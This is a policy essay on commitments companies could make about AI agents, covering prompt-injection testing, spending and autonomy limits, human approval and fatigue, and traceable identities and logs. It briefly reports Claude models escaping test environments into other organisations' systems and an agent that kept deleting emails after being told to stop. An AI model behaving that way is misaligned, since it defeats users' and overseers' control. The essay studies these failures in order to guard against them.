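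Much of the method already exists. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the developer Reflection, describes Gray Swan's competition as a recurring event, with six rounds between late 2025 and August 2026. Gray Swan built it with the UK's AI Security Institute, its American counterpart, and developers including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Reflection is also co-sponsoring a three-week public contest that offers large prizes for attacks on agents as companies sell them. The developers' involvement is a reason for some caution, but because two governments and hundreds of outside attackers also take part, it is hard for a company to make its own test easy.

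A useful commitment would require each report to give, at a minimum, the attack success rate after one, 15 and 100 attempts, separately for email, browsers and any other setting where the product works. The report should also state the product version and date, and the company should test the product with the same safeguards that customers get. The report should include the rate of false alarms, because a company could otherwise score well with an agent that refuses to read many harmless emails.

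Such figures quickly become outdated. A developer can train its next model on last year's attacks and get an excellent score that means little, which is why Dziemian and colleagues plan new scenarios for each round. Companies should therefore promise to report results from the latest round at least every six months while the product is on sale. They also have to make this promise jointly, because a company that tests its agent harder than its rivals do will publish worse figures and may lose customers as a result.

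The publication duty passes all three tests if the method is fixed in advance. The report's contents are precise, companies already produce most of the figures, and anyone with the skill and an account can repeat part of the test. Dziemian and colleagues have released their testing software, but not most of the successful attacks, which criminals could use. I would put this promise first for developers, along with the narrow guarantee on payments for any agent that can move money.

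Deployers need their own version. The firm that sells help with medical bills can't simply repeat the developer's rate, because the firm chose the tools, the permissions and perhaps the filters. It could run the released software against its own product, or at least state whose figure it is quoting and which of its tools the test didn't cover.

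## How can limits be set on what an agent does alone?

A payment cap that the model can't edit protects the patient equally well whether a stranger has hijacked the agent or the agent has misread the bill. This cap is a form of bounded autonomy, meaning limits fixed in advance on what an agent may do without asking. In his area of scope limitations, Mohanty asks companies to set such limits and let users adjust them. He mentions spending limits as one possibility, but companies can also limit many things other than spending.

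### What to limit

| Limit on | Example for the hospital bill | Harm the agent could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of action | It may write to the billing office but not agree to a payment plan | Concede the disputed charge in an email |
| Money | It may spend up to $500 without asking | Pay $400 that the insurer owes |
| Time | It stops after 60 days | Miss a deadline on day 20 |
| Reach | It may contact only the hospital and the insurer | Send the same clerk 20 emails in a day |
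| Reversibility | It may move emails to the bin but not erase them | Bin the hospital's final notice, so the patient never sees it |
| Other agents | It may not create or instruct other agents | Rely on a false statement from the hospital's agent |

Limits need to apply to totals. If the agent has to ask only before a single payment of more than $500, it could pay a $1,400 settlement in three instalments without asking, perhaps because the hospital's website offered instalments. The same can happen if it starts other agents, each with its own $500 allowance. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) ranks the power to delegate as the highest level of autonomy, above acting alone within set bounds. IMDA advises that an agent's authority should generally not be transferable, and that users shouldn't be able to give an agent more authority than they have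 themselves. A company that allows delegation could promise that all agents working on the bill share a single $500 allowance.

A limit on irreversible actions is the hardest of these to define. An agent that books a meeting at the wrong time can move it, but IMDA notes that a change may be hard to reverse once it creates an obligation, such as a contract or a sale. If an agent overpays a patient's hospital bill, the patient can get the money back only if the hospital cooperates, and nobody can unsend an email that accepts the charge. Anthropic wants agents to flag such actions before taking them, but acknowledges that the model often can't see the context that makes an action serious. A company should therefore list the actions it counts as irreversible instead of leaving the model to decide each time.

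### Levels of autonomy

Some researchers sum up an agent's independence in a single level. The idea is older than language models. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces it to a ten-level scale for remote-controlled work under the sea, and the car industry has a similar scale for automated driving. For AI agents, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define five levels by the role that remains for the user. Applied to the hospital bill, they would look like this:

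1. Operator: the patient runs the dispute and calls on the agent for help, for example to summarise the insurance policy.
2. Collaborator: the patient and the agent divide the work, and the patient can take over any part of it at any time.
3. Consultant: the agent plans and does the work but asks for the patient's views along the way, such as whether they would rather settle quickly or keep arguing.
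4. Approver: the agent works alone until it gets stuck, needs a password or reaches an action that requires approval, such as accepting the $1,400 settlement.
5. Observer: the agent contests the bill and pays it. The patient can read a log and switch the agent off, but can't change what it does.

Feng and colleagues argue that an agent's level of autonomy is a design decision, separate from how capable the agent is. A developer could build agents at all five levels with the same model and tools. A company can therefore promise a low level of autonomy today, however good its model is, and can't blame a high level on technical progress. Feng and colleagues think the risks of the observer level probably outweigh its benefits in most cases, though it may be justified in a closed environment where the agent can't affect the outside world.

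A single level is still a crude way to describe a product. The patient may be happy for the agent to check the insurer's records unsupervised but want a discussion before it offers the hospital any money, so it makes more sense to give each kind of action its own level. The numbers are also easy to confuse because scales define them differently. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) compares several scales, including one on which the AI is a "consultant" at level 2 and a "collaborator" at level 3. Feng and colleagues use these words in the opposite order because they describe the user's role, not the AI's. A company that promised to stay at "level 3" would have to name the scale.

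Feng and colleagues propose autonomy certificates, which would let outsiders check an agent's level of autonomy. A developer would give an independent body a working copy of the agent, with evidence that it never acts above a certain level. The body would run its own tests and issue a certificate for that combination of model, tools and environment. If the developer later added a tool, it would have to renew the certificate. This would cover the case that the White House commitments missed, in which a company connects an existing model to people's bank accounts.

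However, the test they suggest for assigning a level does not separate how well an agent works alone from how much it does alone. The agent first attempts a set of tasks with no help. If it falls short of a required success rate, the testers repeat the tasks with more and more user involvement until it passes, and the involvement it needed determines its level. An agent that never consults anyone and often pays the wrong amount would fail the first round, so it could end up with a lower level than a competent agent that works just as independently. A certificate would need to measure directly how much an agent does alone, for example by counting the payments it makes without approval.

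### Singapore's framework

Singapore has turned these ideas into advice for companies. Its digital ministry, MDDI, announced a framework for AI agents in Davos on 22 January in *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). IMDA published a revised version in May after feedback from more than 60 companies. The framework simplifies the scale of Feng and colleagues to four levels of human involvement. At one level, the agent needs approval before significant steps, such as any payment, and at the next, only before critical steps, such as a payment above a set amount.

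IMDA advises companies to choose the level by estimating how likely an error is and how much harm it would do. Long, complicated tasks and exposure to outside systems make errors more likely. Errors do more harm when the agent works with sensitive data, can change records or takes actions that are hard to undo. Some tasks don't suit an agent, and a fixed procedure may work better for them.

The framework's most detailed example is Dayos, a business software company that uses an agent to handle its own IT requests. Dayos scored each type of request on how bad an error would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. About 60% of requests, such as password resets, scored low enough for the agent to handle without an engineer. The employee who made the request still confirms the result, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. For another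 30%, the agent diagnoses the problem and an engineer must approve the fix. The agent doesn't work on the remaining 10%, which include security changes.

A firm that sells help with medical bills could sort its work the same way. Looking up a claim would go in the lowest tier and sending a dispute letter in the middle one, while a human would handle any agreement to take on new debt. But the Dayos figures show only how the company divides its work, not how often the agent gets a password reset wrong, which a customer would want to know before accepting a similar arrangement for their bills.

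The drug maker MSD, another of IMDA's examples, won't allow the highest levels of autonomy until it finishes installing software that enforces its rules while agents run. That condition would work well in a commitment. By default, MSD also confines agents built into other companies' products to those products, because the vendors may not have tested them across several systems.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) gives similar advice from a wider group of more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. A companion report on agents sets out ten principles, including least privilege, checks while the agent runs, the ability to interrupt it, and human oversight. Casper and Mindermann warn that the evidence is much stronger for some of these principles than for others, and that methods for systems of several agents are still being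 researched. A company can therefore make a stronger promise about one agent with a fixed set of tools than about a group of agents that pass work to one another.

### Limits in instructions and limits in software

A company can write a limit into the agent's instructions or build it into the software around the model. The difference shows up when an order is ambiguous. Anthropic gives the example of an order to delete last month's emails "and" those from one person. Suppose the user received 600 emails last month and has 900 from an old colleague, with 40 emails in both groups. The user may want to delete only those 40, while the agent deletes 1,460.

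An instruction to "delete only what the user wants" doesn't help when the agent has misunderstood what the user wants. An instruction to ask before deleting more than 100 emails is better, but the agent may disregard it, or may delete the emails in batches of 50 and count each batch separately. If the mail software counts deletions and stops the agent at 100, the limit holds however the agent interprets its instructions. The software can't tell what the user meant either, but it can stop the agent before the mistake gets large, so that the user can explain. Moving deleted emails to a bin for 30 days would also let the user restore them.

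IMDA recommends limits of this kind wherever possible. In its advice on OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that came with few security controls, IMDA warns that an agent may bypass or "forget" rules in its prompt. Where a company has to rely on less dependable limits, IMDA tells it to add monitoring or human review. Anthropic similarly says that the boundaries of the environment an agent runs in hold whatever the model attempts, and that tight boundaries allow more freedom inside them. The patient can let the agent negotiate without constant supervision because the agent can't spend more than $500.

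Software can't enforce many useful limits, though. A program can check a payment against a dollar cap, but it can't judge whether $1,400 is a fair settlement or whether an email concedes too much. Those limits have to stay in the model's instructions, and the model will sometimes misapply them. A company should state which of its limits software enforces and which depend on the model, because a settings page can make both look equally reliable. A switch labelled "Never agree to a settlement" might block a function in the hospital's payment system, or it might only add a sentence to the prompt.

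### How errors add up

An agent can stay within every limit and still do the job badly. Contesting the bill might take 50 steps. If each step has a 1% chance of error, the chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.99^50, or about 39%. The rule of thumb from Mohanty's interviewee, which multiplies the error rate by the number of steps, gives 50%. Over 200 steps, the rule gives an impossible 200%, while the exact figure is 87%.

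The multiplication correctly gives the expected number of errors, rather than the chance of at least one. A firm that handles 1,000 such bills should expect about 500 errors, even if errors tend to occur together. If errors are independent, about 395 of the bills will contain at least one. The multiplication also never understates the chance of an error, so it is a cautious estimate for short tasks.

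To reduce the chance of at least one error in 50 steps from 39% to 1%, a developer would have to cut the error rate per step from 1% to about 0.02%. It may be easier to catch errors before they do harm. If ordinary software caught nine out of ten errors, for instance by comparing each payment with the amount on the bill, the chance that at least one got through would fall to about 5%.

An early error can also carry through to later steps. IMDA gives the example of an agent that invents a stock figure and later orders far too much or too little. If the patient's agent misreads the insurance policy at the third step, it could carry out the other 47 perfectly and still argue for the wrong amount. A spending limit at the end would not reveal the mistake. The agent could more usefully show the patient the disputed charge and the reason for disputing it before writing to anyone. Anthropic's coding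 agent has a setting like this, in which it researches the task without changing anything and then presents a plan.

### Declining when unsure

In the area of reliability, Mohanty proposes that an agent decline a request when it is uncertain whether its response would be accurate. One method he suggests is topic classification, where software sorts requests by subject and the agent refuses those outside its field. A company can easily promise that its medical billing agent won't give tax advice, but most of a patient's problems will come from medical bills that the agent accepts and then misreads.

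A more ambitious promise is that the agent will recognise when it's likely to be wrong. Anthropic trains its Claude models to ask for clarification when a request is unclear. In Anthropic's research on how people use its agents, Claude asked on 16.4% of turns in the most complex tasks, more than twice as often as in the simplest. As tasks became more complex, Claude's questions increased faster than users' interruptions. Anthropic concludes that the model's uncertainty is at least partly a guide to when it needs help, but says Claude may not always stop at the right moments. Because the figures count only questions, they don't show how often Claude went ahead when it should have asked.

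When an agent declines cases, it also turns away some people it could have helped. Suppose an agent would get 900 out of 1,000 bills right. It declines 150 of them, including 70 of the 100 it would have got wrong. It gets 30 of the remaining 850 wrong, so its error rate falls from 10% to 3.5%. But 80 patients have to contest their own bills even though the agent would have succeeded. A company could lower its agent's error rate further by declining nearly all difficult bills, but the patients it turned away would probably be those who most needed help.

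A reliability promise should therefore state both the share of tasks the agent declines and its error rate on the rest. The company should measure both on tasks as long as those its customers bring, because a low error rate over five steps is weak evidence of a low error rate over fifty. It should also promise that the agent will decline early where it can. If the agent gives up after three weeks of correspondence, it should hand over a summary of its work and the upcoming deadlines.

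### When the barriers themselves fail

Limits set outside the model can fail too. In its coverage of the US accord, Infosecurity Magazine mentioned four cases in which Claude models escaped a test environment and entered other organisations' systems.

These cases are poor evidence of how often a billing agent would exceed its authority, because an agent that can only write to a hospital and make one payment has far fewer ways to cause trouble. But they weaken any promise that isolation will always hold. A company that relies on isolation should promise to attack its own barriers before each release, stop the agents when a barrier fails, and tell anyone affected within a fixed time.

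A developer could also announce in advance how often a model may exceed its authorised scope in testing before the company delays its release. Without a published threshold, customers have to trust that the company will hold back an unreliable model even when a competitor is about to launch.

### Testing a promise on limits

A company could promise precise limits: "Your agent will spend no more than $500 on a task without asking you, including payments by any agent it uses. It can't permanently delete anything, and it stops after 60 days. Software outside the model enforces all three limits." This is better than "Our agent acts within appropriate boundaries," which is too vague.

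A company can keep a promise to limit what its agent does alone if every payment and deletion passes through software the company controls. An agent that clicks through websites is harder to limit, because the software may not recognise which button makes a payment. In that case the bank should enforce the limit, for example through a payment card with only $500 available. Companies can't yet promise that their agents will always interpret orders correctly or decline when they should, but they can promise to publish how often their agents get tasks wrong and how often they decline them.

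Outsiders can check the spending limit by opening an account, asking the agent to pay $600 in two parts, and seeing whether it stops. To check reliability, a consumer group could make up bills with known errors and count how many the agent handles correctly, but the agent would have to handle about 300 in a row without a mistake for the group to be 95% confident that its error rate is below 1%. Customers cannot examine the barriers around a developer's internal tests, so only an auditor with access to those systems could confirm that the barriers work.

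## Which actions should wait for human approval?

An agent that reaches a $500 limit has to stop until someone decides whether it may continue. Under human oversight, Mohanty asks companies to build such approval steps, especially for "high-stakes decisions", but doesn't say which decisions those are. If a company defines them too narrowly, the agent may accept a bad settlement without asking, while too broad a definition will send the user so many requests that they stop reading them.

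### What counts as high-stakes

The simplest rule is to require approval for any payment above a set amount. Software can check the amount without relying on the model, and users can choose a limit that suits their income. But the amount is a poor guide to the consequences, since a first instalment of $90 could commit a patient to a 20-month payment plan.

A second definition covers actions that nobody can undo. This definition would produce few approval requests. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), only 0.8% of nearly a million tool calls appeared irreversible. Claude classified the calls one at a time, and almost half came from software engineering, so the share could be very different for medical bills. Reversibility also sorts some actions badly. The agent would have to ask before emailing the clerk a thank-you note, because nobody can unsend an email, but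 it could cancel the patient's insurance without asking if the insurer allowed customers to rejoin a month later.

Legal effect is a better guide for agreements. The GDPR gives people special protection against fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. That protection was written for organisations that make decisions about people, but by the same test, the patient's agent should wait for approval before it accepts a settlement, signs a payment plan or gives up a right to appeal. The legal effect isn't always obvious. For example, an agent that politely agrees that a charge "looks correct" might concede the whole dispute.

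Mohanty's interviewees singled out effects on life, safety and livelihood. This definition comes closest to what people care about, but it is also the hardest to apply, because a bill of $1,800 could leave one patient unable to pay rent and barely matter to another.

No single definition is enough, so a company should combine several into a published list of actions. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) suggests including transfers, deletions, password use, permission changes and messages to outsiders, and argues that each needs its own explicit rule. The company should sort its agent's tools into these categories by hand where it can. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had a language model sort 120 tools by their descriptions, then simulated a ban on each kind of action, which missed 14% of the tools it should have stopped.

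### A rule for the hospital bill

| What the agent does | Steps |
|---|---|
| Goes ahead and keeps a log | Reads the bill, the policy and the hospital's replies; looks for earlier payments; drafts letters |
| Goes ahead and reports the same day | Asks for an itemised bill; chases a late reply; pays charges that the patient doesn't dispute, up to $500 in total |
| Waits for approval | Sends the first letter disputing a charge; concedes a charge; accepts a settlement or payment plan; pays more than $500 in total; sends medical details to anyone new; asks for a new permission |

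If an action fits two rows, the stricter row applies. A $300 payment that the hospital would treat as settling the bill has to wait, even though it is below the spending limit. The first letter waits because it sets out the patient's case, and the patient may notice a mistake, such as the wrong date for the scan. Later requests for routine information don't need the same check.

The rule also has to cover a patient who doesn't answer. Silence shouldn't count as approval, but an agent that waits indefinitely could miss a deadline. It could ask the patient at least a week before the deadline, send one reminder, and then ask the hospital for more time, since that request doesn't commit the patient to anything.

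### Four forms of oversight

Companies often describe all human oversight as keeping a "human in the loop". *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) uses that phrase only for a person who approves each decision. A person "on the loop" monitors the system and steps in when something looks wrong, and a person "over the loop" sets its goals and reviews overall results. Dhanorkar (2026) found in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* that software developers do some of their oversight before the agent starts, by restricting it and planning with it.

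Approving each action gives a person the most chances to prevent harm and takes the most effort. Approving a plan takes much less. The patient might read a five-line plan, approve it and leave the agent to carry it out. But as *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out, someone who approves a high-level plan can't catch a low-level error. If the plan is to pay the undisputed charges, the patient won't see the agent enter $480 instead of $408.

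Checks partway through a task can save time. In *When Should Users Check?* (2025), an experiment with 48 participants, confirming at intermediate points reduced task completion time by 13.54% compared with confirming only at the end, and 81% of participants preferred it.

Monitoring lets the agent work without pausing, as long as someone is watching and can stop it. The stop control must not depend on the model following instructions. Yan recounts that a safety researcher told an agent to confirm before acting, but it began deleting messages from her inbox and carried on when she told it to stop. A button that withdraws the agent's permissions would have stopped it. Monitoring suits a ten-minute task better than a six-week dispute, because the patient won't watch for six weeks and could miss a bank transfer that takes seconds.

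Reviewing an action afterwards is enough if the person can still undo it. A company can make actions reversible by having the agent save drafts, move emails to a bin or schedule a payment for the next day so that the patient can cancel it. This works well for the middle row of the table but poorly for a settlement, because a patient who doesn't check their phone that day would be bound by it.

### What a person needs before they can approve anything

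An approval means little unless the person has enough information, time, competence and authority to refuse.

The request should show the amount, the recipient, what the patient would be agreeing to and whether they can reverse it. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents damaging files. Requests that showed the computer command but not what it would do to the files contributed to 31 of them. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) adds that the person needs an independent basis for judgment. The software should therefore take the amount from the payment itself and link to the hospital's original letter, because an agent that has misread the letter will also summarise it wrongly.

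Better interfaces won't solve every problem with human oversight. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested a new way of displaying an agent's steps. People found errors faster and felt more confident, but their final answers were not meaningfully more accurate.

One practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) admitted approving requests without much thought when rushing to finish something. The same could happen at the firm that sells help with medical bills. An employee who has to clear 400 requests in an eight-hour shift has 72 seconds for each, even without breaks.

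The person who can check an action may not be the person entitled to approve it. The patient knows whether they had the scan but probably can't judge a billing code. The firm's employee can, but has no right to settle the patient's debt. The firm could have the employee check the calculation first and then ask the patient to decide. The employee also needs to be free to say no. They will learn to approve if they have to justify every refusal to a manager but never an approval.

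European law will require much of this for high-risk AI systems. Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, interpret and override their output, and stop them. Another article requires deployers to assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Neither article generally requires a person to approve every action.

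The Digital Omnibus postponed Article 14, along with other rules for high-risk AI, to 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, it applies only from 2 August 2028. Article 14 would cover an agent that an insurer uses to price health insurance, but probably not one that contests a single patient's bill, so a voluntary promise would still be useful after those dates.

### Do people catch an agent's mistakes?

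Anthropic has published unusually detailed figures on how people supervise its coding agent, Claude Code. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that new users let it run without approving any actions in about 20% of sessions. Among users with around 750 sessions behind them, this rose to more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer ones. (A turn is a stretch of work between one stop and the next.)

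Anthropic interprets this as a change from approving every action to monitoring, which is plausible. But The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* gives a more cautious reading, that experienced users don't intervene much more often. Interruptions also aren't necessarily safety checks. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections, and another 17% of interruptions happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much.

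Claude Code users approve 97% of requests to take a single action but reject 39% of the plans it presents, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most requests are harmless, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. To test whether people notice dangerous requests, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor and, partway through each session, replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. They caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests.

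An automated check stopped 937 of the same commands, or 89%, including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers stopped only six that the check had let through, so using both would have raised the total to 943. Based on this result, Anthropic made the automated check the default on most of its paid plans in August. Under the earlier default, Claude Code asked before changing anything.

These results warrant caution because Anthropic was testing its own product and the testers weren't working on projects they cared about. Anthropic also found serious unrequested harm in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. But users had chosen their own settings, so the two groups may have been doing different work. For high-stakes changes to live systems, Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves.

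People without a software background did better in Yan's experiment, though not well. Each of 113 participants supervised a simulated agent through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the user's request. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of those seven actions. They were quite selective, with 88% allowing an unrequested call to the airport but only 21% allowing a public post announcing that the user was travelling. These actions were unwanted rather than clearly dangerous, so the result is hard to compare with Anthropic's.

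Two problems could explain such results. Approval fatigue, the consent fatigue that Anthropic warned of, comes from too many requests. Automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's suggestion over one's own judgment, can affect even the first request. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes a 1999 flight experiment in which people followed automated advice they wouldn't have reached themselves and checked their instruments less. In a 2020 study, dermatologists became less accurate when an AI system showed them a wrong answer.

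In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) looked for fatigue in real work by following 400 people through 11,429 reviews of code written by AI agents. Reviewers approved 27.9% of submissions in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the last tenth, while their comments on the code fell by 22%. Approval of code written by humans fell over the same period, so the reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general. The agents' code may have improved, and the study had no direct measure of its quality. Yu and colleagues still think habit is the likelier explanation, because reviewers who approved more also tended to comment less.

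*Looks Fine to Me* (2026) is closer to a test of automation bias. Its 36 participants completed programming tasks with an agent whose work was sometimes correct, sometimes visibly broken and sometimes wrong in ways that weren't obvious. Participants often missed the hidden defects while feeling highly confident. They ran general checks that couldn't have revealed the problem, or saw evidence of it and misread it. Similarly, a patient who checks that a letter is polite and has the right account number could miss a wrong billing code.

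### Would asking less often help?

Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions, of which 10 are harmful. A reviewer who has to approve all 1,000 pays little attention and catches 30% of the harmful ones, or three. Now suppose software ranks the actions by risk and sends only the top 50 to the reviewer. Those 50 include eight of the harmful ones. The reviewer has more time for each action and catches 80% of the eight, or about six. The total caught doubles, even though two harmful actions never reach the reviewer.

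The rates in this example are assumed, and the result depends as much on the share of harmful actions the reviewer catches as on how well the software sorts the actions. If the top 50 contained only three of the harmful ones, the reviewer would catch two or three, and the patient would be no better off than if the reviewer had checked everything and caught three. If the top 50 contained eight, the reviewer would have to catch more than 37.5% of them to do better.

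Yan's experiment gives companies some reason to doubt that people pay more attention when they get fewer requests. In one group, a model handled eight of the 18 actions and asked participants about the other 10, including all seven that went too far. They blocked only 53.9% of those seven, slightly less than the group that was asked about everything. A third group wrote their own rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each kind of action. They chose "ask" 81% of the time, received about 11 requests each, and approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. Overall, they blocked about 40% of unrequested actions. However, part of this third group was not randomly assigned, and a cut from 18 requests to 10 is much smaller than one from 1,000 to 50.

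Anthropic's figures suggest a small gain from asking for approval selectively. If a reviewer catches 5% of harmful actions when asked about everything and 17% when asked about 50 actions, the average number caught rises from 0.5 to about 1.4, so more than eight of the 10 still get through. At those rates, a payment cap and a way to undo mistakes protect the patient more than any approval screen.

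Better sorting of which work needs review can also save effort. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work but 29.6% of the other's. A firm choosing between two agents to handle medical bills should therefore ask how much review each one needs as well as how often it is right.

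Companies can also help keep reviewers alert. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends moving reviewers between tasks, adding deliberate friction and tracking whether they disagree with the agent less over time. Yu and colleagues suggest rechecking long runs of approvals by one person. These measures suit the firm's employees better than the patient, who will approve perhaps six things in the whole dispute.

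### Who takes the blame

Many companies told Mohanty that overseeing every step would remove much of the benefit of using an agent, and that people should step in only for high-stakes decisions. The evidence on fatigue supports them. Anthropic also argues that effective oversight requires being able to intervene when it matters, not approving every action. Companies also have a commercial interest in fewer interruptions. Anthropic reports that business customers who use its automated check complete about 25% more pieces of code.

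Critics worry that human approval at the remaining steps will become a formality. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh (2026) borrow the term "moral crumple zone" for someone who absorbs the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent. They cite the 2025 launch of ChatGPT agent, when OpenAI told users "you're always in control" because the agent would ask before taking consequential actions. If the patient approves a $1,400 settlement based on a wrong summary, the company could argue that the patient is responsible because they approved it.

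Passi and Singh want developers to make an agent's work easier to inspect, and deployers to give its overseers time, training and authority. They don't ask for more approval steps, which wouldn't answer this criticism. Better models won't solve the problem either. Passi and Singh argue that a highly reliable agent can be harder to supervise than an unreliable one, because people become complacent.

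The companies are right about how often to ask, but they shouldn't treat every approval as shifting responsibility to the user. A fair promise would be that an approval covers only what the screen showed. The patient would then be responsible for choosing to settle at $1,400, and the company would be responsible for telling the patient that the insurer had refused to pay a charge when it had agreed to. Professionals who sign off on an agent's work take on additional duties.

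### A promise about approval

The promise that "a human is always in the loop" is too vague to pass the test of precision. A better promise would list the actions that need human approval, as in the table above, and state what each request shows, how long the agent waits and what it does if nobody answers. It would also say that a refusal always stops the action.

A company can keep this promise with current technology wherever the action passes through software it controls. The promise is harder to keep for settlements agreed by email, because software has to recognise a concession in ordinary prose. The company could reduce the risk by holding every email to the billing office that mentions an amount or an agreement, though this would create some unnecessary approval requests. It can't promise that people will notice mistakes, but a firm with its own reviewers can plant false requests among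 the real ones and publish the share the reviewers catch. That figure is more useful than the approval rate, since 97% approval could mean that the agent is very good or that reviewers have stopped reading the requests.

Outsiders can test whether an agent waits for approval before taking the actions on a firm's list. A consumer group could open an account, invent a hospital bill, pose as the hospital to offer the agent a settlement, and see whether the agent waits for approval before accepting. The group could also check that the payment matches what the approval screen showed. It can't watch the firm's employees at work, so it would need the firm's records to learn whether they read what they approve. Those records would have to show how long employees took, how often they refused and how many planted errors they caught.

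## How can an agent's action be traced to someone responsible?

Suppose the hospital receives an email accepting its $1,400 settlement offer, and a month later the patient says they never agreed to it. Mohanty hopes that the identification markers in his attribution area will build trust and discourage misuse. But a marker answers only one of the five questions in this dispute:

- Identification: which agent sent the email?
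- Authentication: did that agent really send it, or did someone else use its name?
- Authorisation: had the patient allowed it to accept settlements?
- Recording: what did the agent read and do before it sent the email?
- Liability: who bears the loss if the acceptance was a mistake?

Software can supply evidence about identity, permissions and past actions, but liability depends on law and contracts. Everyone might agree that the patient's agent sent the email, had permission only to negotiate and misread the offer, but still disagree about whether the patient, the firm that runs the agent or the developer of the model should pay.

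### Which agent was it?

*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "agent identifier" for anything that indicates whether an AI agent is involved in an interaction, and which one. An identifier resembles the watermark some developers add to AI-generated images, but it has to cover everything the agent does, including a bank transfer.

The identifier should point to the particular agent working on this patient's bill, because thousands of agents may run on the same model. Chan and colleagues point out that even agents built on the same system can have different tools and behave differently because of their prompts. The hospital also needs a person or company it can hold to an agreement. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), a later paper by Chan and other co-authors, treats linking an agent to a legal identity as a separate measure.

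Identifiers are easy to fake. A browser tells each website its name in a line of text, the user-agent string, and any program can send any name it likes. Signed requests solve this problem:

1. The firm creates two matching keys. It keeps the private key secret and publishes the other on its website.
2. Whenever the agent contacts a website, the firm's software uses the private key to compute a signature from the details of the request, including the time and the site's address.
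3. The website uses the public key to check the signature. The check fails if someone has altered those details or signed with a different key.
4. The website also rejects old signatures, so a thief can't copy a request and send it again next week.

The Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards, is developing Web Bot Auth, a standard that lets automated visitors sign their requests. OpenAI already signs the requests of its ChatGPT agent. A valid signature shows that the request came from someone with the firm's private key. It doesn't identify the patient or show what the patient allowed. An agent that a stranger has hijacked through prompt injection will also produce valid signatures.

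### What was it allowed to do?

The easiest way to let an agent into the hospital's website is to give it the patient's password. But the hospital's records would then show only that the patient logged in, and nobody could later tell the agent's actions from the patient's. The OpenID Foundation, which maintains a common standard for signing in to websites, warned about this in *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) and recommended credentials that show an agent is acting on someone's behalf.

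South and colleagues (2025) describe such credentials in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*. Their design uses one credential for the user, one for the agent, and one that records what the user has delegated to the agent. For the hospital bill, it could work like this:

1. Maria Lopez, the patient, signs in through a service that the hospital trusts to confirm her identity.
2. The firm issues a credential with its own name and the agent's number.
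3. Lopez approves a credential that connects the two. It lets the agent negotiate over this bill for 60 days but not accept a settlement.
4. When the agent contacts the hospital, the hospital's software checks the signatures and the expiry date, and whether Lopez has withdrawn her approval.

With this system, the hospital would have known at once that the agent had no authority to accept $1,400, and could have asked Lopez. The credential therefore protects both the hospital and the patient. Like an approval step, the credential works less well for emails written in ordinary prose.

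Tracing an action is harder when one agent delegates to another. If the agent passes the bill to a specialist in billing codes, the specialist's credential should name both agents and carry fewer permissions than the original. The OpenID Foundation considers existing standards adequate for simple cases within one organisation, but not yet for chains of agents that cross several organisations. Chan and colleagues note that no method exists for determining when an agent has created another agent. If an agent does so without telling anyone, it could become impossible to trace the new agent's actions to someone responsible.

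### What did it do?

Mohanty considers recording an agent's actions more urgent than explaining them, which he regards as intractable. For the disputed settlement, a useful log would include the hospital's offer as the agent received it, the exact email the agent sent, the permissions it had at the time and any approval from the patient. An explanation the model generates afterwards is much weaker evidence, because it may not match why the agent sent the email.

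Nobody outside the firm is likely to have a full record of what the agent did. Chan and colleagues note that the deployer generally has access to everything an agent does, while a tool provider sees only what concerns its own service. The bank has a record of the payment and the hospital has the email, but only the firm can connect them. To protect privacy, though, a deployer may choose not to keep what the agent reads. The log would then show that the agent accepted $1,400 but not whether the hospital's letter was misleading.

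The firm also has a reason to alter a log that makes it look bad. India's "AI Chain" proposal, which Mohanty describes as still in its infancy, addresses this by linking each record cryptographically to the one before. A common way to do this is to include in each new record a hash of the previous one. A hash is a short code that software computes from data, and it changes if the data changes. If someone changes $1,400 to $1,800 in record 12, its hash no longer matches the one stored in record 13.

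The firm could get around this by changing record 12 and then recomputing every later hash. To prevent that, it has to give the latest hash to someone else at regular intervals, for example by including it in each email to the patient. Any later change to the earlier records would then be detectable. But a linked record can still be wrong or incomplete. If the agent misreads a bill, the chain will preserve the wrong amount, and if the agent acts outside the software that keeps the log, the chain won't record that action.

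### Identity codes in China

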